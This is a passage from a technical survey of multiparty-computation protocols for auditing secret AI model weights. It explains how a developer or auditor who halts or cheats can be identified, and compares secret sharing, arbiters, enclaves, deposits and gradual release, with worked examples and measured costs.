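The cheaters can also choose which of them is named. If a cloud company takes part in the audit as a separate party and colludes with the developer, the two can stop the run in the cloud company's name, leaving the developer unidentified. *Catching MPC Cheaters* (Cunningham, Fuller and Yakoubov, 2016) proposes a stricter definition, in which every honest party learns the names of all who broke the rules. It also proposes "openability", which lets a designated group of parties recover the inputs. Few developers would agree to that for model weights, since the group could then take the model.

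In a two-party audit, only outsiders such as the regulator need to be told who stopped, and this definition doesn't help them. It restricts only what honest parties conclude, so a dishonest auditor can tell the regulator anything. The regulator needs public verifiability, which *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort via Vindicating Release* (Cohen, Doerner and colleagues, 2024) defines by adding observers. Observers receive whatever the referee sends to all participants and can't influence the run. The guarantee holds even if every participant cheats. A colluding developer and auditor couldn't show an observer a false result for the inputs they entered, though they could agree to enter easy prompts.

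### Commit, broadcast and prove

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson published a protocol with identifiable abort in 1987, long before anyone studied the property systematically. For an audit with a developer, an auditor and a regulator, it goes like this:

1. Each party commits to its input. The developer commits to the weights and the auditor to the prompts.
2. The parties jointly toss coins to fix the random numbers that each of them will use. Each party's numbers stay secret, but the party is committed to them.
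3. They run a protocol that is secure against semi-honest parties and broadcast every message, so that all three receive the same thing.
4. With each message, the sender attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the protocol prescribes exactly this message, given the sender's committed input, its random numbers and the messages so far.
5. If a proof fails or a message doesn't arrive, everyone stops and records the sender's name.

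After the first two steps, the values a party has committed to and the messages everyone has seen fully determine its next message. Without the joint coin toss, the party could pick "random" numbers that suit it. The party can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its message is correct without exposing the weights. Everyone checks the same message and proof, so everyone reaches the same conclusion about the sender.

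The proofs in the fourth step take a lot of computing because they have to cover the internal workings of the encryption as well as the computation itself. Ishai and colleagues instead use a proof in which the prover simulates, on its own computer, a group of servers that check the claim together. The prover commits to a full record of what each server did. The other parties then randomly pick fewer than a third of the servers, and the prover opens the records of those servers.

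The few records that the other parties open reveal nothing about the secret. If the prover falsified only a few records, the other parties will almost certainly open an honest one, which still shows the correct answer. If it falsified many, they will probably open two that contradict each other. In both cases they name the prover.

### Setup and broadcast

These methods need some setup before the run starts. Ishai, Ostrovsky and Seyalioglu (2012), in *Identifying Cheaters without an Honest Majority*, proved that oblivious transfer between pairs of parties is not enough to identify cheaters with unlimited computing power, even though it is enough for ordinary security with abort. The result rules out any setup that only gives matching random values to pairs of parties. If the developer and the auditor disagree about the private values they share, the regulator has nothing to check their claims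 against.

Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas showed that a setup involving all the parties at once is enough. In such a setup, a trusted dealer gives the developer a random string *r* with a signature on it, and gives every other party a key for checking that signature. To commit to a message *m*, the developer broadcasts *m* ⊕ *r*. To open the commitment, it publishes *r* and the signature. If the signature is invalid, everyone names the developer. The signatures are designed so that a cheater can't make one that is valid for one honest party and invalid for another, so the honest parties agree on whether to name the developer.

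The parties don't need a real dealer if they accept ordinary cryptographic assumptions. Ishai and colleagues let them create the dealer's values themselves with a protocol for oblivious transfer. This is consistent with the 2012 result, which treats oblivious transfer as a sealed box that produces no transcript. When the parties run a real protocol, they can later check its transcript against the random numbers they committed to.

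They still need broadcast, however, because identifiable abort itself implies secure broadcast, as Baum and colleagues point out. Suppose the parties use a protocol with identifiable abort to compute the function that gives one sender's message to everybody. The honest parties all receive either the same message or the name of the same party that caused the abort. If that party is the sender, they all record a blank, and otherwise they drop that party and repeat the protocol. They always end up in agreement, which is what broadcast provides. Identifiable abort is therefore impossible in any setting where broadcast is impossible.

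Building a broadcast out of private messages takes extra rounds. According to Baum and colleagues, a standard authenticated broadcast among *n* parties needs a number of rounds at least proportional to *n*. Cohen, Collins and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Round Complexity of Dishonest-Majority MPC* that when nearly all of the *n* parties may cheat, no broadcast with identifiable abort over private channels finishes in a constant expected number of rounds. With unanimous abort, a constant expected number is possible if a fixed fraction of the parties is honest. These limits matter mainly for large groups and hardly affect an audit with three participants.

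### Investigating only after a failure

Proving that every message is correct is wasted work if nobody cheats, so the parties could instead run a protocol without proofs and investigate only when something goes wrong. Each party commits to its random numbers at the start. If the run fails, everyone opens these commitments and replays the run, and whoever sent the first message that doesn't match the replay is the cheater.

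A replay also requires revealing the inputs, which in an audit are the weights and prompts. Protocol designers therefore split the computation into a preparation phase and a later online phase. The preparation phase produces random values, such as the triples used for multiplication. If it fails, the parties can open everything and throw it away, because the weights and prompts enter only in the online phase.

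Even the preparation phase needs care, because a cheater may cause a failure after seeing its own output. The simulator in the security proof would then have to generate random numbers consistent with both the messages it generated for the honest parties and the output the cheater has seen. Ishai and colleagues avoid this problem by having the parties first compute signed shares of the output, which reveal nothing individually. If the run fails before anyone publishes a share, no output exists yet and opening the random numbers is safe. If it fails later, the cheater is whoever didn't publish a properly signed share, and nobody has to open anything else.

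Cohen, Doerner and their co-authors use a technique they call vindicating release, in which an accused party clears itself by revealing certain committed values in a fixed order. Suppose Alice has sent Bob values by oblivious transfer, and Bob complains that they were inconsistent. Bob first commits to what he received, so that he can't change his claim later. Alice then opens both messages of every transfer, including those Bob didn't choose. If the messages are consistent, the parties blame Bob for making a false accusation. Otherwise, they blame Alice.

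Bob's complaint can leak one of his secret bits to Alice, through the selective failure described earlier, and identifying her afterwards doesn't undo the leak. The protocol limits the damage by having Bob encode his secret in more bits than it needs, so that any small group of them looks random.

### Whose inputs come out

Some of the building blocks in this approach have only a weaker property, which Cohen, Doerner and their co-authors call input-revealing identifiable abort. If the run aborts, the cheaters are identified, but they learn the inputs of all honest parties. A developer that halted an audit would be named, and it would learn the auditor's prompts without having to reveal its own weights.

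If an audit used this weaker version for the whole computation, a dishonest auditor could send one bad message, accept the blame and receive the model's weights. To deter this, the penalty would have to outweigh the value of the model, and no sensible developer would take part on those terms.

The complete protocol avoids this problem by using the input-revealing parts only in the preparation phase, where the inputs are random numbers that nobody will use again. In the online phase it relies on check values. For each share *x* that the developer holds, it also holds a tag *t*, while the auditor holds a secret key δ and a number *k* such that

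*k* + *t* = δ·*x*.

In a small example modulo 101, let *x* = 7, *t* = 20, δ = 13 and *k* = 71. When the developer sends the share 7 and the tag 20, the auditor checks that 71 + 20 = 91 = 13 × 7. If the developer changes its share to 8, it needs the tag 33 to pass the check, and without knowing δ it can only guess. Real protocols use numbers so large that a guess is almost certain to fail.

If the check fails, the auditor publishes δ and *k*, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The auditor committed to both numbers in the preparation phase, so it can't invent others that make an honest developer look guilty. If the auditor complains but refuses to publish δ and *k*, it takes the blame. The weights stay secret because the published numbers concern only the check. Once δ is public, though, anyone can forge tags, so the parties must discard the remaining material from that run.

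The phases must be separate in the software as well as in the proof. The developer enters each weight by adding a random mask and broadcasting the sum. If an investigation later opened those masks, anyone who had kept the broadcasts could subtract the masks and read the weights. Before agreeing to a protocol, a developer should find out which values an investigation can open at each stage.

### From unanimous to identifiable abort

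Check values of this kind normally work between pairs of parties. Rivinius says they take little computation to create and verify, but their overhead usually grows with the number of parties, and there is no obvious way to make them work for outside clients. Public-key commitments let outsiders check a claim easily, but they take more computation and usually need extra zero-knowledge proofs. Rivinius combines the advantages of both by replacing the pairwise check values with global ones.

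*Multi-Committee MPC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this technique to add identifiable abort to a protocol that had only unanimous abort. The protocol is for groups in which a fixed proportion of the parties, less than half, is honest. It divides the computation into layers and assigns each to a committee whose size doesn't grow with the group. "Handoff gates" pass the secret values from one committee to the next. To add identification, the paper changes when the checks take place and introduces a "king" party, which reduces the communication the others need to open shared values. The result is the first protocol with identifiable abort in this setting whose communication doesn't grow with the number of parties.

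Small committees are useful because a large enough random sample almost always includes an honest party. If a tenth of all parties are honest, a randomly chosen committee of 200 has less than one chance in a billion of having no honest member. An audit between one developer and one auditor has too few parties for this kind of sampling, but the method could become relevant if many independent servers held shares of the weights.

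Kondi, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *Putting the OPTI in Round Optimal IA-MPC in the Plain Model*, showed how to turn any protocol with unanimous abort into a two-round protocol with identifiable abort if fewer than a third of the parties may cheat. They also proved that if more parties may cheat, three rounds are necessary under a standard method of proof, even when honest parties are allowed to name different culprits.

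### Two accounts of one silence

If the auditor and the developer exchanged messages privately, the regulator has only their conflicting accounts of a halt. Kondi and Ravi proved that no protocol can settle such a dispute over private channels if half or more of the parties may cheat. With two parties, their argument reduces to comparing two runs. In one, the developer sends nothing. In the other, an honest developer sends everything, and a dishonest auditor deletes each message unread. The auditor has the same data at the end of both runs.

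Suppose a protocol always left an honest auditor with evidence that would convince the regulator, either a certificate that the developer was silent or a message signed by the developer. In the first run, the auditor would have to get this evidence without the developer's help. If it got a certificate, a dishonest auditor could produce the same certificate in the second run and frame an honest developer. If it got a signed message, it would have forged the developer's signature. So no such protocol exists. The proof holds for any number of rounds, even if everyone's signing keys are publicly registered and the cheater only drops messages.

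The developer has the same difficulty proving that it sent a message. It could ask for a signed receipt after every message, but the auditor can withhold the receipt, and the two sides then argue about whether the auditor sent it.

A *wrong* message is much better evidence than a missing one. If the developer signs two different messages for the same step, anyone can use the pair at any time to prove that it cheated. A signed message with an invalid zero-knowledge proof is also enough, provided that outsiders can check the proof. In some interactive proofs, only the person who chose the challenges has reason to be convinced. Baum and colleagues cite a two-party protocol whose certificates of cheating take up less than 400 bytes, though it was built for a weaker kind of security in which cheaters risk being caught.

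Other messages are wrong only in context, for example because they don't fit a random number that both sides agreed on. To judge these, the regulator needs a reliable record of the earlier messages. Each party could include in every signed message a hash of everything exchanged so far, so that neither can later present a different history. The hashes wouldn't help if the final message is missing, so a developer that wants to hide a bad result would do better to go silent than to send something false.

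### Witnesses and public boards

The impossibility no longer holds if cheaters are in the minority. Suppose the regulator joins the run as a third party and at most one of the three cheats. In Kondi and Ravi's protocol, the developer signs each message and sends it to the auditor and the regulator. Each of them then forwards what it received to everyone, or signs a statement that it received nothing. Two such statements make a certificate of silence. Neither the auditor nor the regulator can frame the developer without the other's signature, though they could do so together.

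With this method, a protocol that used *r* rounds of broadcast takes 2(*r* + 1) rounds of private messages. The method also requires the regulator, or a witness it trusts, to be online for the whole audit. Messages meant only for the auditor can be encrypted, so the witness needn't see their contents.

The alternative is a public board where each party posts its messages, encrypted where necessary, by a fixed deadline. After the deadline, anyone can see whether the developer's slot is empty. Blame then depends on what appeared on the board rather than what arrived at the auditor's computer, and both sides have to trust the board. Kondi and Ravi review several ways to provide such a board. A blockchain adds delays, fees and further assumptions. A central coordinator is simpler, but a malicious one could drop an honest party's messages and make it look as if that party had stopped. With a commercial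 messaging service, the parties may be able to check logs to see who failed to respond, but they then depend on that company's records.

An empty slot still doesn't show why the developer failed to post. Its data centre may have lost power, or someone may have flooded its connection with traffic just before the deadline. The standard definitions assume a synchronous network, in which every message sent in one round arrives before the next round begins. Without that assumption, the other parties can't tell an honest party with a slow connection from a cheater that has stopped.

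*Asynchronous MPC with Abort* (Appan, Heath and Ren, 2026) establishes what remains possible when some parties' messages have no guaranteed delivery time. If up to *t* of *n* parties may cheat, even selective abort is possible only if the protocol has to tolerate fewer than (*n* − *t*)/2 such slow parties. In a two-party audit with one possible cheater, that limit is one half, so the protocol can't tolerate even one slow party and still guarantee a result when both sides are honest. The paper also proposes a separate definition of identifiable abort for such networks, because the standard one doesn't carry over.

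The deadlines need a margin for honest faults, and the margins add up. If the developer has 200 messages to post and a day's grace for each, it can stall for more than six months without missing a deadline. A limit on total delay would prevent this. So would a protocol with few rounds, such as the garbled-circuit protocol of Baum and colleagues, in which the number of rounds doesn't grow with the depth of the computation.

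### How an honest developer clears itself

An auditor can make an honest developer look guilty in several ways. It can claim that an encrypted message on the board was unreadable. It can skip its own turn and blame the developer for not continuing. It can also send a message that fails a security check, which forces an honest developer to stop.

In their setup protocol, Ishai and colleagues handle a recipient's claim that a message was unreadable. To send a message *m*, the sender takes a fresh encryption key *K* from the random numbers it has already committed to, broadcasts *m* ⊕ *K*, and privately opens the commitment to *K* for the recipient. If the recipient complains, the sender publishes *K* so that the recipient can decrypt *m*. In an audit, outsiders could then also read that one message, which the auditor was entitled to read anyway. If the protocol already protects the weights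 from the auditor, this does little harm, as long as the developer never reuses *K*.

To show who skipped a turn, the rules have to state who must send the next message at every point. The regulator can then find the first missing message without relying on either side's account. If the developer posts its message and the auditor misses the following deadline, the board shows that the developer was not the party that stopped.

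A developer that receives a faulty message from the auditor must complain publicly, by posting the signed message and evidence that it is invalid before the developer's own deadline expires. If its software simply shuts down after the failed check, it leaves an empty slot, just as a cheater would. If the evidence depends on a secret key, the protocol must let the developer reveal that key without exposing the weights, as the check values do. An ordinary protocol with unanimous abort has no complaint step, so an honest developer using one would have to ask the regulator to take its word.

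The developer also needs a fallback if the board rejects or loses its message. It could send the same signed message directly to the regulator before the deadline, or post it on a second board run by a different operator. Both sides would have to agree on the fallback before the audit starts, because a copy that arrives after the deadline doesn't show when the developer tried to send it.

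## Ways to secure a result despite a party that stops

A regulator that knows who halted an audit still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. Cleve's theorem rules out a general remedy inside a two-party protocol, so designers add something from outside, such as extra servers, an arbiter, special hardware or money. Some of these can give the auditor a verdict after the developer leaves. Others only ensure that a developer that leaves hasn't seen the verdict, or that it loses money if it has.

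### Sharing the weights among servers

The developer can't stop an audit alone once other computers hold its weights in a form that lets them finish. The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing, which hides each number in a curve. To share a weight *w* among five servers so that any three can recover it, the developer picks random numbers *a* and *b* and sends server number *i* the value

*f*(*i*) = *w* + *a*·*i* + *b*·*i*²,

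modulo a large prime. Take *w* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, with the small prime 101. The servers then receive 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points fix a curve of this kind, so the first three servers can together compute 3·12 − 3·21 + 34 = 7. Two points fit a curve through every possible weight, so two servers learn nothing.

The auditor shares its prompts in the same way, and the servers compute on the shares. When each server multiplies two of its shares, the results lie on a curve of degree four, which takes all five points to determine, so one server that stops would block the computation. *Revisiting Fairness in MPC* (Dachman-Soled) solves this with an "outer" layer of sharing. Before the run, the parties also share each party's internal state among the whole group. If one drops out, a majority of the group can reconstruct its state and carry out its remaining steps.

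A different technique, dispute control, handles servers that stay in the run but send false values. Beerliová-Trubíniová and Hirt introduced it in 2006, and *SLIDE* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses it. The servers divide the computation into segments and check each one before going on. If a check fails, they compare records until they find two servers that contradict each other about a message between them. At least one of the two is lying, but the others don't need to find out which. They record the dispute, repeat the segment, and arrange the rest of the run so that it doesn't depend on messages between those two.

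Two honest servers are never in dispute. With five servers and two cheaters, at most seven of the ten pairs can be in dispute, so an audit of 100 segments repeats at most seven segments. A server in dispute with three others must be a cheater, and the rest exclude it. Gao and colleagues use this technique to upgrade a protocol for shuffling shared data from security with abort to guaranteed output delivery. The servers can do without an excluded cheater because any three of them together hold the whole model.

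In the running example, the developer might send shares to servers run by the auditor, the regulator, a university, a cloud company and itself. Once the servers have checked that the shares are consistent with each other and match the published commitment, the developer could switch off its own server and bribe one other operator without preventing the verdict. In return, the developer has to trust that no three operators will pool their shares and read the weights. Some implemented systems use helper servers in a similar way.

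It would rather have a system that keeps the weights secret even if all the other operators collude. That wish conflicts with guaranteed delivery. If any three servers can finish the audit without the other two, then three colluding operators can also finish it in private, as often as they like, with prompts of their own choosing. The number of servers that can safely collude and the number that can stop without doing damage must therefore add up to less than the total. With five servers, the developer and the auditor can choose among these combinations:

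| Servers that can collude without learning more than the verdict | Servers that can stop without preventing a verdict |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |

A developer that wants protection against everybody else has to make itself indispensable, which also lets it stop the run. Dachman-Soled faces the same conflict when slightly more than half of the parties may cheat. If the outer layer lets a small enough group replace the parties that left, there are enough cheaters to open it themselves and read a later round's values in advance. Dachman-Soled avoids this for the majority vote, but the construction relies on special features of one protocol and doesn't carry over to other functions.

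### An arbiter for disputes

The developer may be more willing to accept a third party that never touches the weights and has nothing to do unless something goes wrong. Cryptographers call this the optimistic model. In the version that Bentov and Kumaresan (2014), in *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols*, summarise, the parties pay a subscription to a trusted server, which restores fairness when someone breaches it. For an audit with a one-bit verdict, it could work like this:

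1. The developer and the auditor agree on a random bit *k* and keep it from the arbiter.
2. They run an ordinary protocol that provides security with abort. It gives each of them one share of the verdict *v*, and an encryption of *v* ⊕ *k* that only the arbiter can open.
3. Once both confirm that they have the encrypted value, they swap shares and read the verdict.
4. If a confirmation or a share doesn't arrive, either side can send the encrypted value to the arbiter, who opens it and sends *v* ⊕ *k* to both.

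The developer may still receive its outputs first and stop before the auditor has any. But it learns nothing from its own share, and if it asks the arbiter, the auditor gets the answer too. Once the auditor holds the encrypted value, the developer can't prevent a verdict. The arbiter never learns the verdict, because it doesn't know *k*. The encrypted value should also contain check values that only the joint computation could have produced. Otherwise, the developer could send the arbiter a forged "pass".

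This approach also assumes an impartial arbiter that responds when called. The regulator is an obvious candidate. If it secretly helped the developer, the developer could learn the verdict without the auditor learning it, and the audit would be no fairer than an ordinary one, but the weights and prompts would stay private. Bentov and Kumaresan object that the honest party has to do extra work after every breach while the cheater essentially goes unpunished. This objection is weaker for audits than for commercial exchanges, since an auditor mainly wants the verdict.

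### Enclaves, clocks and the power switch

An enclave is much like the imaginary referee. In *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, Pass, Shi and Tramèr (2017) worked out how closely the two match. One difference is that every message to or from an enclave passes through its host computer, whose owner can't read or alter the messages but can drop them or turn off the power.

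Cleve's lower bound therefore still applies to enclaves without a trusted clock. Such an enclave can't measure how long it has waited for a message, and its host can pause it for a week without leaving a trace inside. If both sides have enclaves with trusted clocks, though, they can compute any function with a delayed form of fairness. Pass and colleagues give this protocol:

1. The two enclaves exchange the weights and the prompts over an encrypted channel. Each computes the verdict and withholds it from its owner.
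2. Each enclave sets a timer for releasing the verdict, which at first has an astronomically long time to run.
3. The enclaves take turns to send each other an acknowledgement, and each halves its timer whenever it receives one.
4. If nobody interferes, both timers soon run out and both owners read the verdict.

If one side learns the verdict by round *r*, the other learns it by round 2*r*. Suppose the developer cuts the connection when its own enclave is set to release the verdict about 12 days after the start. The auditor's enclave will then release it within about 24 days of the start. The developer can't prevent this, because the auditor's timer runs on the auditor's premises, where the developer can't switch it off. But the weights are also there, and only the chip protects them.

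The protocol doesn't guarantee a verdict within a human lifetime, even when the outcome counts as fair. A developer that expects to fail can cut the connection after the first few turns, when both timers still have billions of years to run.

Two parties can toss a fair coin when only one of them hosts a clocked enclave. The enclave tosses the coin, sends the result to the other party in round 3 and shows it to the host in round 4. The host can block the message, but it must decide before seeing the result, and if it does block it, the other party tosses its own coin. This method doesn't work for an audit, because the auditor has no way to replace a missing verdict. A developer hosting the enclave could block the message in round 3 and still read the verdict in round 4, leaving the auditor without one.

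Pass and colleagues prove that no better schedule works for every function. In their proof, two parties exchange signatures on a contract. The party that sends the last message already has what it needs, so it can stop just before sending. In a fair protocol the other party must then be able to finish without that message, so the message is unnecessary. Repeating the argument removes every message in turn, until the parties are exchanging signatures without communicating, which is impossible unless somebody can forge them. The argument fails if both parties have enclaves with clocks, because each removal can multiply the waiting time until the wait is effectively endless. One party having a clock isn't enough, because a party without an enclave can skip any wait by running the rest of its own program immediately.

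It is a strong assumption that the clock can be trusted. Trach, Faqeh and colleagues (2021) point out in *T-LEASE* that enclaves don't come with a trusted source of time and that a hostile host can easily manipulate the system clock.

If only the auditor receives the verdict, one enclave without a clock is enough to keep the result from the developer. A developer that hosts the machine can still shut it down, as the host of the 2026 pilot could have done. If a neutral data centre hosted the machine instead, the developer could no longer shut it down after loading its weights. The developer would then depend on the data centre not to attack the chip, and the auditor would depend on the data centre to keep the machine running.

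### A verdict that opens only in public

*Fairness in an Unfair World* (Choudhuri, Green and colleagues, 2017) objects that timers let the cheater determine the length of the delay. It instead uses a public bulletin board, which has much the same role as the arbiter. The developer and the auditor each choose a random secret and run an ordinary protocol that gives both of them the verdict in encrypted form. Decrypting it requires a receipt showing that someone has posted both secrets on the board. The two sides then swap secrets. If the developer receives the auditor's secret and stops responding, it must post both secrets to read the verdict, and the auditor can then read it too.

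The receipt counts only if the board issued it within an agreed period. Without this limit, the developer could wait until the auditor had stopped watching the board. An auditor that has sent its secret has to keep watching until the period ends. If nobody posts by then, nobody ever learns the verdict, so a developer can still halt the audit without knowing the verdict.

Choudhuri and colleagues give two ways to lock the verdict. The first, witness encryption, encrypts a message so that anyone with a proof of a particular mathematical statement can read it, but the known schemes are too slow for practical use. Their prototype therefore uses the second, enclaves that check the receipt and unlock the verdict. A cryptographic protocol does the computing, so the weights and prompts never enter these enclaves. Someone who broke the hardware could read the verdict early but would get nothing else.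 In the timer protocol, such a break would expose the model.

Browser makers and certificate authorities already run public logs of website certificates that could serve as the board. The prototype used a Bitcoin test network and accepted six consecutive blocks as a receipt. In principle, a developer could forge those blocks in private and read the verdict alone. At July 2017 prices, Choudhuri and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $28,000 per block on the main Bitcoin network, or $168,000 for six, which a company with a major product at stake could afford. They suggest using a trusted clock to limit the time for a forgery. A board that signs its receipts would avoid the problem as long as its operators were honest.

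### Deposits

Bentov and Kumaresan accept that a cheater can see the result and leave, and they make it pay. Their building block is a conditional payment. A sender locks up a sum that the receiver can claim by publishing a certain secret before a deadline, and if the receiver doesn't, the sender gets the money back. With the penalty written as *q*, a two-party audit would go as follows:

1. An ordinary protocol gives the auditor one share of the verdict and the developer the other, with public commitments that let anyone check a published share.
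2. The auditor deposits *q*, which the developer can claim by publishing both shares before a late deadline.
3. The developer deposits *q*, which the auditor can claim by publishing its own share before an earlier deadline.
4. The auditor publishes its share and collects *q*. The developer can now work out the verdict. It publishes both shares and collects *q* in turn.

If both sides finish, neither gains or loses money. If the developer reads the verdict and stays silent, the auditor keeps the developer's *q* and gets its own deposit back. An auditor that never publishes its share learns nothing and causes no loss. Both shares end up on a public ledger, so the joint computation must mask the verdict if the two sides want to keep it private.

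How large *q* must be depends on what the developer would lose by finishing. Suppose a "fail" would delay a product and cost $150 million, while an unexplained halt would cost $30 million in lost trust. After reading a "fail", the developer loses $150 million if it finishes and $30 million plus *q* if it stops, so the deposit deters it from stopping only if *q* is more than $120 million.

The auditor has to lock up the same amount, which few auditors could do. With a regulator as a third participant, the last party in line deposits 2*q*, and in larger groups the deposits grow in proportion to the number of parties. Kumaresan, Vaikuntanathan and Vasudevan later made this scheme more efficient. A bank as escrow agent could remove the need for the auditor's deposit by returning the developer's money when the developer publishes its share. The bank could also pay any forfeited money to a charity,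 because an auditor that stood to collect $120 million from a missed deadline would have a motive to cause one.

Choudhuri and colleagues doubt that penalties deter a party that values the result highly enough, and say that parties often can't put a value on a result. In an audit, the developer knows the cost of a "fail" much better than whoever sets the deposit. If that cost were $2 billion, the developer would lose less by forfeiting a $120 million deposit to suppress the verdict.

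### Deadlines in disputes over AI computations

Protocols for checking AI services that work with blockchains also rely on deposits and deadlines. A company runs a model for a customer and posts the answer along with a deposit. If nobody objects within a set period, the answer is final. *TAO* (2025) describes a full protocol of this kind. The company commits to the model, the input and the output. A challenger who disagrees with the output also puts down a deposit, and the company then divides the computation into slices. The challenger recomputes the slices to find the first wrong one, the company divides that slice again, and they repeat this until a single operation remains.

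On four models with 1,000 to 5,000 operations each, splitting in two at every step took 11 to 13 steps. The challenger's recomputing took between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation as running the model once. Different graphics chips round numbers slightly differently, so the protocol tolerates small discrepancies. No attacks succeeded in changing a model's answer while staying within limits measured on real chips. Under looser limits derived from worst-case rounding theory, up to 2.4% of attacks succeeded against a language model with eight billion weights.

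A cheater could drag out such a dispute by not replying, so each move needs a deadline, and a party that misses it has to lose. TAO has a similar rule in its last step, where the challenger can demand a proof that the disputed operation stayed within the theoretical limits. A company that doesn't produce a valid proof loses the dispute and its deposit.

TAO also gives a formula for the penalty. Let *C* be the cost of running the real model, *C*′ the cost of cheating with a smaller one, *d* the chance that a cheater loses its deposit, and *e* the chance that an honest company does. Cheating doesn't pay if the penalty exceeds

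(*C* − *C*′) / (*d* − *e*).

Suppose the real model costs $1,000 to run and the small one costs $100. If 5% of cheaters lose their deposits and honest companies never do, the penalty must exceed $18,000, which is twenty times the $900 saved. The penalty for halting an audit doesn't need to be multiplied this way, because everyone can see a missed deadline and *d* is close to 1. Mistaken penalties matter more for halted audits. If an honest developer has a 1% chance of missing a deadline because of a power failure, a $120 million deposit costs it an average of $1.2 million per audit.

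These protocols can't audit a secret model as they stand, because the challenger needs the weights to recompute anything. The same is true of *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025), in which the parties narrow a dispute first to one layer of the model and then to one matrix multiplication. *EigenAI* (2026) comes closer to what an audit would need, because a randomly chosen committee repeats the computation inside enclaves, which could hide the weights from its members, and then votes on whether the output matches byte for byte. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, all such schemes delay a final result until the dispute period ends, but zero-knowledge proofs, the main alternative, take orders of magnitude more computing than running the model.

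The deadline rule is easier to apply to AI audits than the rest. A developer and an auditor could agree that whoever misses a deadline on the public board loses, which for the developer would mean a "fail". This always produces an entry in the record, but not always a measurement of the model.

### Releasing the verdict slowly

Gradual release needs no arbiters, hardware or money, but Gordon and Katz criticised it for favouring the side with more computing power. A pass/fail verdict is a single bit, so the parties can't release it in pieces. Instead, the joint computation gives each side a copy of the verdict encrypted with an 80-bit key that the other side holds. The two sides then take turns sending one bit of the key they hold, with a proof that the bit is genuine. If one side stops, the other tries every combination of the bits it hasn't received.

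Suppose the developer stops just after receiving a bit, when it lacks 50 bits and the auditor lacks 51. If the developer can test a trillion keys a second, it needs at most 19 minutes. An auditor that can test a billion a second needs up to 26 days. The extra bit gives the developer a twofold advantage, and its faster computers multiply that by 1,000. The developer can also choose when to stop. If it stops when it lacks 70 bits, it needs up to 37 years and the auditor up to 75,000, so in practice neither gets a verdict.

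Time-lock puzzles reduce the advantage of owning more computers. A solver opens one by squaring a number billions of times modulo a large number whose factors nobody knows. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so a thousand chips are no faster than one. A faster chip still helps, though. If the developer's best chip is three times as fast as the auditor's, it opens a puzzle in eight hours that takes the auditor's chip a day.

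A single puzzle isn't enough, because the developer could take its copy and stop before the auditor has one. The parties would have to swap a series of puzzles, each taking half as long to solve as the one before. The developer could then get the result 6 times faster than the auditor, with a factor of 2 from stopping at the right moment and a factor of 3 from its faster chip. The enclave timers of Pass and colleagues are based on this idea, but they count time instead of computing work, which leaves only the factor of 2.

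Bentov and Kumaresan note that the number of rounds in gradual release grows with the security parameter even for two parties, while their deposit scheme needs only a few. Gradual release also requires the auditor to guess how much computing power the developer will use.

### Refusing before the start

If the developer refuses to enter its weights, none of these constructions can produce a verdict. The servers have no shares to compute on, the enclaves hold no weights, and the arbiter and the bulletin board have nothing to unlock. The deposit scheme doesn't penalise the refusal either, because in Bentov and Kumaresan's protocol a party that declines to make its deposit loses nothing and the others get their money back.

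A regulator could require every developer to place shares of a new model with independent servers, or a copy in an enclave at a neutral data centre, before anyone has chosen the test prompts. A later refusal could not then prevent a verdict on that version of the model, though the developer would have to hand over each new version as well.

Deposits and deadlines don't require the developer to provide its weights in advance. If a developer had to lodge a deposit when it applied for permission to sell a model, and lost it unless an audit finished by a certain date, it would lose as much by refusing to start as by stopping halfway. A rule that a missed deadline counts as a "fail" could apply to the first deadline, for entering the weights, as well as to the last. But a contract or the law must bind the developer to these terms before the audit begins.

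## Measured costs in implemented protocols

Cryptographers have built several protocols that either identify a party that stops or finish without it, and have timed them on machine-learning tasks. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, the protocol closest to an AI audit.

### Receipts and audits in Arc

Arc is for models that several organisations train on data they can't show each other. Banks might train a credit model this way, on servers that hold only secret shares of their customer records. A customer denied a loan could ask for an audit months later, for instance to find out which details counted most against them. The banks would probably have shut the servers down by then, so they would have to supply the model and the data again, and they could supply different ones.

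After training, the model's owner gets a receipt with commitments to the data, the model and the random numbers used in training, along with signatures from the data owners and the servers. When a customer gets a decision, the servers add commitments to the customer's details and the decision, and the model's owner signs the whole receipt. In an audit, the servers check these signatures, starting with the newest, and compare everything the parties enter with the commitments. If the model doesn't match, the servers stop the audit and name the model's owner. An honest customer accepts only valid receipts, and a cheater can't make a valid receipt that incriminates someone else.

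The comparison has to be cheap, because a model has many weights. Arc treats the weights *x*₁ to *x*_d as the coefficients of a polynomial

*g*(*z*) = *x*₁*z* + *x*₂*z*² + … + *x*_d*z*^d,

and uses a type of commitment whose size doesn't grow with *d*. Once the owner has entered the weights, the parties draw a random number β. Each server evaluates the polynomial at β on its own shares, without exchanging any messages, and together they open the result. The owner must then prove that the committed polynomial has the same value at β.

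If the weights are 7, 3 and 5 and β is 2, the committed polynomial evaluates to 14 + 12 + 40 = 66 modulo 101. If the owner enters 7, 4 and 5 instead, the servers get 70, and the owner can't prove that the commitment matches. Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree on at most *d* points, and real systems choose β from so many numbers that a false match practically never happens. The value at β would reveal a little about the weights, so the owner first adds a random mask and commits to that too.

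Earlier systems either recomputed a hash of the weights inside the secure computation or committed to every weight separately. The table shows what each method adds to one pass through the training data, on a local network with semi-honest servers. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated some of the larger figures from shorter runs.

| Model | Parameters | Secure training | Added by Arc | Added by hashing | Added by separate commitments |
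|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3,000 | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 545 seconds | 570 seconds |
| LeNet (images) | 431,000 | 123 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours | 22 hours |
| AlexNet variant (images) | 3.9 million | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
| BERT (text) | 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

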